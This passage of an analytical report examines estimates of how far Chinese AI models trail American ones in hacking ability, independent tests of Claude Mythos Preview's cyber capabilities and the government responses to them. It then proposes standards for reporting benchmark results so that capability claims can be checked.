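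UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, one week after the launch. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved on about 20. These results were preliminary, and the institutes based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on the software-flaw test alone. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, took the results to mean a lag of about six months in an interview for the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

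In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword, the chairmen write that the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They say an unnamed American developer reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview.

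Mythos Preview had come out five months earlier, so by the chairmen's example the lag had shrunk from six months to five. AISI had already estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months in its earlier measurements. The foreword also cites a US government finding that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model at hacking to date. This finding doesn't show that the model equalled Mythos Preview, because the best open-weight model can still be well behind the best closed one.

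The chairmen have a better argument if the emphasis is on "safely". Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so a model with Mythos-level skills could do serious harm even if American models had moved further ahead. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in June that officials should look at what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are (CNAS (2026)). The House report gives an example from South Korea, where public reports linked a series of break-ins at banks and other financial institutions to an attack tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, which trailed OpenAI.

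It is unclear how much any of these estimates affected policy. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees also drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, and outsiders cannot check the classified briefings. The committees’ report makes recommendations but does not itself change any rule.

People with different views of the gap also supported similar policies. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic called for tighter export controls because it believed Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. McGuire thought the gap was holding at six to eight months and wanted to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power. Since both a shrinking gap and a steady one could justify stricter controls, an error of a few months in estimating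 the gap probably changed few people's views on policy.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the system card, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. The company claimed large improvements in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access first so they could repair their own software.

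Critics objected to the conditions of a widely quoted test in which Mythos Preview successfully attacked a web browser in 72% of attempts, compared with about 1% for an earlier Claude model. Anthropic had used a copy of the browser that lacked some important defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which the browser's makers had already fixed. Without those two flaws, the success rate was 4.4%.

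In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport argued that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims about their own models. He wrote that early outside tests suggested Mythos was a version of Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks.

The critics were right that 72% is a poor estimate of how often the model could break into a fully protected browser. But a low success rate can still matter for a safety threshold, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 89%. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and a model may fail at the same point every time. Treating 4.4% as evidence of safety would still be unwise.

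### Independent tests of Mythos Preview

Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on tests it had used since 2023. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, and no model had solved any at that level before April 2025. In the simulated network attack, it completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These results count against the view that Anthropic had merely tuned an old model for a few public tests.

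The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI also expected the model to do better with a larger computing budget.

AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, based on an industrial site. A government that had treated this failure as proof of safety would have been proved wrong within weeks. AISI cautioned that the failure did not prove the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. According to Epoch AI, AISI later found that the version Anthropic released in April completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Some early outside tests had used a weaker, unfinished version, which Epoch AI says was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5.

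Epoch AI's review in June supported Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws. It combined the hacking benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but the direction is clear. Anthropic ran its own models on one of the newer tests and gave the full records to the test's developers, who verified them.

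The claim about finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already good at finding flaws, and Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

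### What governments did about Mythos

AISI responded to its results by advising organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. This was sound advice even if Anthropic had exaggerated.

The new models also exceeded AISI's forecasts, which help governments prepare. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the projected growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A department still planning with the November estimate would have been badly underprepared, even though the estimate was honest.

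On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to make sure it complied. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

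Anthropic said the government had cited national security concerns, which does not show whether officials relied on the company's claims, independent tests or classified information. The order also covered newer models than the one AISI and most of the critics had examined. AISI had already published its April results, and Epoch AI's review came out the day before the order, so officials had independent support for the claim that the Mythos models were unusually good at exploiting flaws. No benchmark score could settle whether that ability justified cutting off foreign users.

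## Writing a capability claim that others can check

Buyers and regulators can allow for flaws in a score only if they know how the developer obtained it. A developer that wants others to check its claim should state at least these eleven things, most of which fit on one line.

| What to state | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Test version, and any tasks left out or changed | Comparing scores from different sets of tasks |
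| Number of tasks | Presenting a lead of a few tasks as a large one |
| Harness, including prompts, tools and web access | Crediting the model with a gain that came from the software around it |
| Reasoning effort | Comparing one model's maximum setting with another's default |
| Attempts per task, and the rule for combining them | Comparing a best-of-five score with a single attempt |
| Budget: limits on tokens and time, and the cost per task | Hiding that a lead took far more computing, or that a cut-off caused a low score |
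| Date of the runs | Claiming a lead that a newer model has already ended |
| Source and settings of each rival's score | Using an outdated score, or one from worse conditions |
| Uncertainty, including the error on the lead itself | Mistaking luck for ability |
| Contamination checks and what they found | Counting leaked answers as ability |
| Whether the tested system is the one on sale | Advertising a score that customers cannot get |

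Even the name of a test can be ambiguous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The score is the accuracy Artificial Analysis measured on the "advanced-math" part of MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family. A reader who compared it with another model's score on a different MATH test would learn very little.

The entry on rivals takes the most work, because the developer has to give the version, harness, effort and number of attempts for every score it takes from another source. If it cannot find these details, it should say so next to the score.

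"We checked for contamination" is almost useless to readers unless the developer also reports the method and the result. Suppose a model solves 405 of 500 tasks, or 81%. The developer's check flags 40 tasks as possibly leaked, and the model solved 38 of them. Its score on the other 460 is 367/460, or 79.8%. Ganhotra wants this kind of second score published. The developer should also recalculate rival models' scores on the same 460 tasks, since those models may have seen the same answers.

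All these entries describe tests that the developer chose to report. Readers could detect selective reporting only if the developer also listed all its tests, preferably in a plan published before running them. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to such a plan, and the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

A complete record does not help much if the main claim goes beyond what it supports. Oh argues that authors should choose words that fit the statistics they already have, which requires no new experiments. Oh considers "state-of-the-art" a marketing term and prefers "ranks first on this benchmark" when gains are narrow or inconsistent.

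The table gives an honest version of the boast "Our model sets a new state of the art in coding, with 81% on test T" for each of three levels of evidence. The first version uses the scores from the earlier example, and the other two assume the developer had better results.

| Evidence | Honest wording |
|---|---|
| Weak: one run each, and a lead of eight tasks | "Model A solved 405 of the 500 tasks in test T (version 3) on 2 November, and model B solved 397. The difference is within the margin of error." |
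| Moderate: identical settings, and a lead of 18 tasks | "Model A ranks first of the four models we ran on test T (version 3), with 83.0% against 79.4% for model B. The lead is 3.6 points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.9). Every model had one attempt per task, in harness H at maximum effort." |
| Strong: an outside laboratory ran six models on ten coding tests that it had chosen beforehand | "Model A had the highest average of six models on laboratory L's ten coding tests in November. It beat model B, the runner-up, on eight of the ten, and would keep its lead over B if any two tests were removed." |

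The win rate and breakdown point in the third version would both pass Oh's checks. The third version still doesn't call model A the best at coding, because ten tests cannot cover everything programmers do. It also doesn't call model A "state of the art", because that would require a search for every published result on those tests, including results from models the laboratory did not run.

Oh concedes that rewording a claim is not enough, because readers may take "ranks first" to mean "is better". The remedy is to print the win rate and effect size next to the claim.

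A company with only the weak evidence would probably rather not publish the first version. Researchers have a similar problem, since an author who hedges competes for publication with authors who do not, and reviewers often ask for comparisons with the state of the art. Oh therefore wants conferences to set the rule for everyone, and cites medicine as a precedent. Medical researchers use the CONSORT checklist to disclose how they ran a trial, and the GRADE system to rate the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation.

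This could work for conference papers. But company launch pages have no reviewers, so customers, journalists or regulators would have to apply the pressure.

### What developers disclose now

Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the minimum information needed to repeat it. For an ordinary test, they required only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For tests in which a model acts as an agent, they also required the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule. The plan and limits were missing for every agent test.

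Developers disclosed fewer of the basic settings than independent testers did. The database had results from both for 180 pairs of a model and a test. For these pairs, the developers' entries contained on average 0.0% of the basic settings, and the independent testers' entries contained 16.6%.

Reporting of settings is probably somewhat better than these figures suggest. Much of the database comes from leaderboards and the output of testing software, so it may lack a setting that a developer gave in a footnote to a long report. Some reasoning models also do not let users choose a temperature. But anyone comparing models through public databases would still find these settings missing.

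A second measurement of the same model would help reveal errors, but 98.2% of model-test pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Not all of these differences point to a mistake, because the threshold doesn't account for chance, and two extra correct answers on a 30-question test exceed it.

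Developers' safety reports contain more detail than launch tables, but they also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological dangers.

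For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. The Opus 4 report reached 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports available, so the typical report was probably worse. Each of the three had a gap that could mislead a reader:

- **o3:** On a test of virology troubleshooting, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. When the test's makers used their harder version, in which a model must find all the correct choices, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did disclose the format, but not that it could hide a difference between the models. (The two versions also had slightly different questions.)
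- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On the virology test, though, the experts had taken the harder version.
- **Claude Opus 4:** Anthropic reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing an example. Readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

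Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report by adopting its competitors' reporting practices. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities. The last omission matters most when a model is near a capability threshold.

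The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, suggests that openness has declined. The average score fell from 58 to 40, according to the 2026 AI Index, as cited by Gringras and Salahshoor. The Transparency Index covers much more than testing, including training data and the effects of a model's use. Its questions and the companies it covers also changed between the two editions, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. But it is evidence against the hope that voluntary disclosure would steadily improve.

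### Five proposed standards

Several groups have tried to standardise what a report should contain. Their proposals differ mainly in which part of the claim they cover and who has to do the work.

| Standard | What it covers | Who does the work | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Settings, documentation, source and comparability of any benchmark result | Mostly software, which collects published data | In use on 5,816 models; links with the AI platform Hugging Face under way |
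| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in developers' reports (28 criteria) | The developer | Unclear; the three reports came out before it did |
| VERSIO-AI | Model versions and settings in research papers (13 items) | Authors, with journals checking | Released for public comment |
| Ganhotra's audit trail | Soundness of the test behind a score | Whoever publishes the score | An essay from November 2026 |
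| NIST AI 800-2 | Choosing, running and reporting automated tests | The evaluator | A voluntary draft that an international guide already builds on |

Ganhotra's rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", is mainly meant to expose faults in the test. The other standards mostly help readers find out how a model was run, and that information would not have revealed that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

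VERSIO-AI comes from Gringras and Salahshoor's study of outdated models in research. They designed it as an addition to medical reporting standards and as a standalone checklist for papers those standards don't cover. They want journals to enforce it, and funders to require the disclosures and pay for access to current models. This is the most realistic enforcement plan of the five, because journals can refuse papers and funders can refuse grants, although it would not affect a company's blog post.

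CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released the first public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That still appears to be the latest version. Researchers at Princeton University commented that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and urged NIST to add reliability. A model can score 80% by solving the same 80% of tasks on every run, or by having an 80% chance of solving each task. A customer could learn to work around the failures in the first case, but could not predict them in the second.

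In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 models on three tests to demonstrate a statistical method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using an AI system.

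The clearest sign that AI 800-2 is being taken up is *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Under the guide, evaluators should grade every model's answers in the same way but may adapt the prompts when measuring the most each model can do. They should record every change to the set-up, the reason for it and its effect on the score. This record would show whether someone had tried ten set-ups and kept the best. They should also compare automated grades with human judgements on a sample of answers.

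The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it have no common rule for how strongly to word a claim. The guide also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible. This gives providers of the most capable models a stronger reason to keep good records, but the Code concerns risk assessments rather than the results tables published when a model launches.

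Evaluation Cards have the best chance of spreading quickly because their software needs no cooperation from developers. Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, partly because the work duplicates what they already do for other reports. The software also shows readers what is missing. A policy official might see the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", while a researcher can see the list of missing settings. But the software can't recover a setting that nobody published, so it is most useful for embarrassing developers into following one of the other standards.

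### Objections to disclosure

One reason for developers to withhold some of this information is that publishing it could help others game a test. That is a real risk for questions, answers and marking rules, but most entries in the list, such as the test date and the number of attempts per task, would not help anyone raise a score. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary. Publishing one question from a test of several hundred would hardly affect the scores.

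The cost of testing is a better reason to run fewer tests than to disclose less about them. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' index. At that rate, a 500-task test would cost about $13,000 to run once and $133,000 to run ten times, not including tests of rival models. The international network says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

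A tester with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more tasks rather than more runs. If B is the variance between tasks in a model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task, then n tasks with k runs each give:

SE = √((B + W/k)/n)

For a model that scores 81%, B and W add up to 0.154. If they are equal, running 500 tasks once each gives a standard error of 1.75 points. Running 100 tasks five times each costs about the same but gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Repeated runs make sense when a test has no more tasks, as with a 30-question mathematics exam. A developer that can afford only a small test can still report the result honestly by using the weakest of the three wordings.

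Companies that regard their harness as a trade secret can keep the code private and still disclose the tools, the limits and the number of attempts. They can also run the model in a public harness and report both scores, for example "81% in our own harness and 76% in harness P". A company that refuses to do either should claim the score for its whole system, not for the model. Outsiders still couldn't rule out that the private harness contained answers to the test, so someone independent has to inspect it. STREAM accepts a third party's confirmation in place of details withheld for security reasons, and the same arrangement could work for trade secrets. Evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do these checks if their agreements covered this work.

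Private tests are the hardest to check, because keeping the questions secret prevents leaks but also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems went uncorrected for more than a year, and outsiders could not have found most of them. Using matched public and private sets partly solves this, because outsiders can inspect the public questions. If one model's score drops much more than other models' scores from the public set to the private set, that model may have learned the public answers.

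This works only if both sets of questions are large. With 250 questions in each and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/250), or 3.6 points, so leaked answers that added five points to the public score could easily go unnoticed.

Another answer is for a trusted body to keep the questions and run the tests. NIST began such a programme, called AITE, in summer 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme tests models on data that their developers have not seen. Participation is voluntary, and the first phase accepts only a limited number of outside models. NIST has warned against reading too much into early results, because the programme starts with few datasets.

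A trusted tester cannot keep questions completely secret if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the questions have to be sent there. The tester can limit the damage by replacing the questions regularly, and can publish the old ones so that outsiders can check them for errors. This compromise is workable for most subjects, but publishing detailed questions about biological weapons is not safe, so readers will have to trust someone who has seen them.
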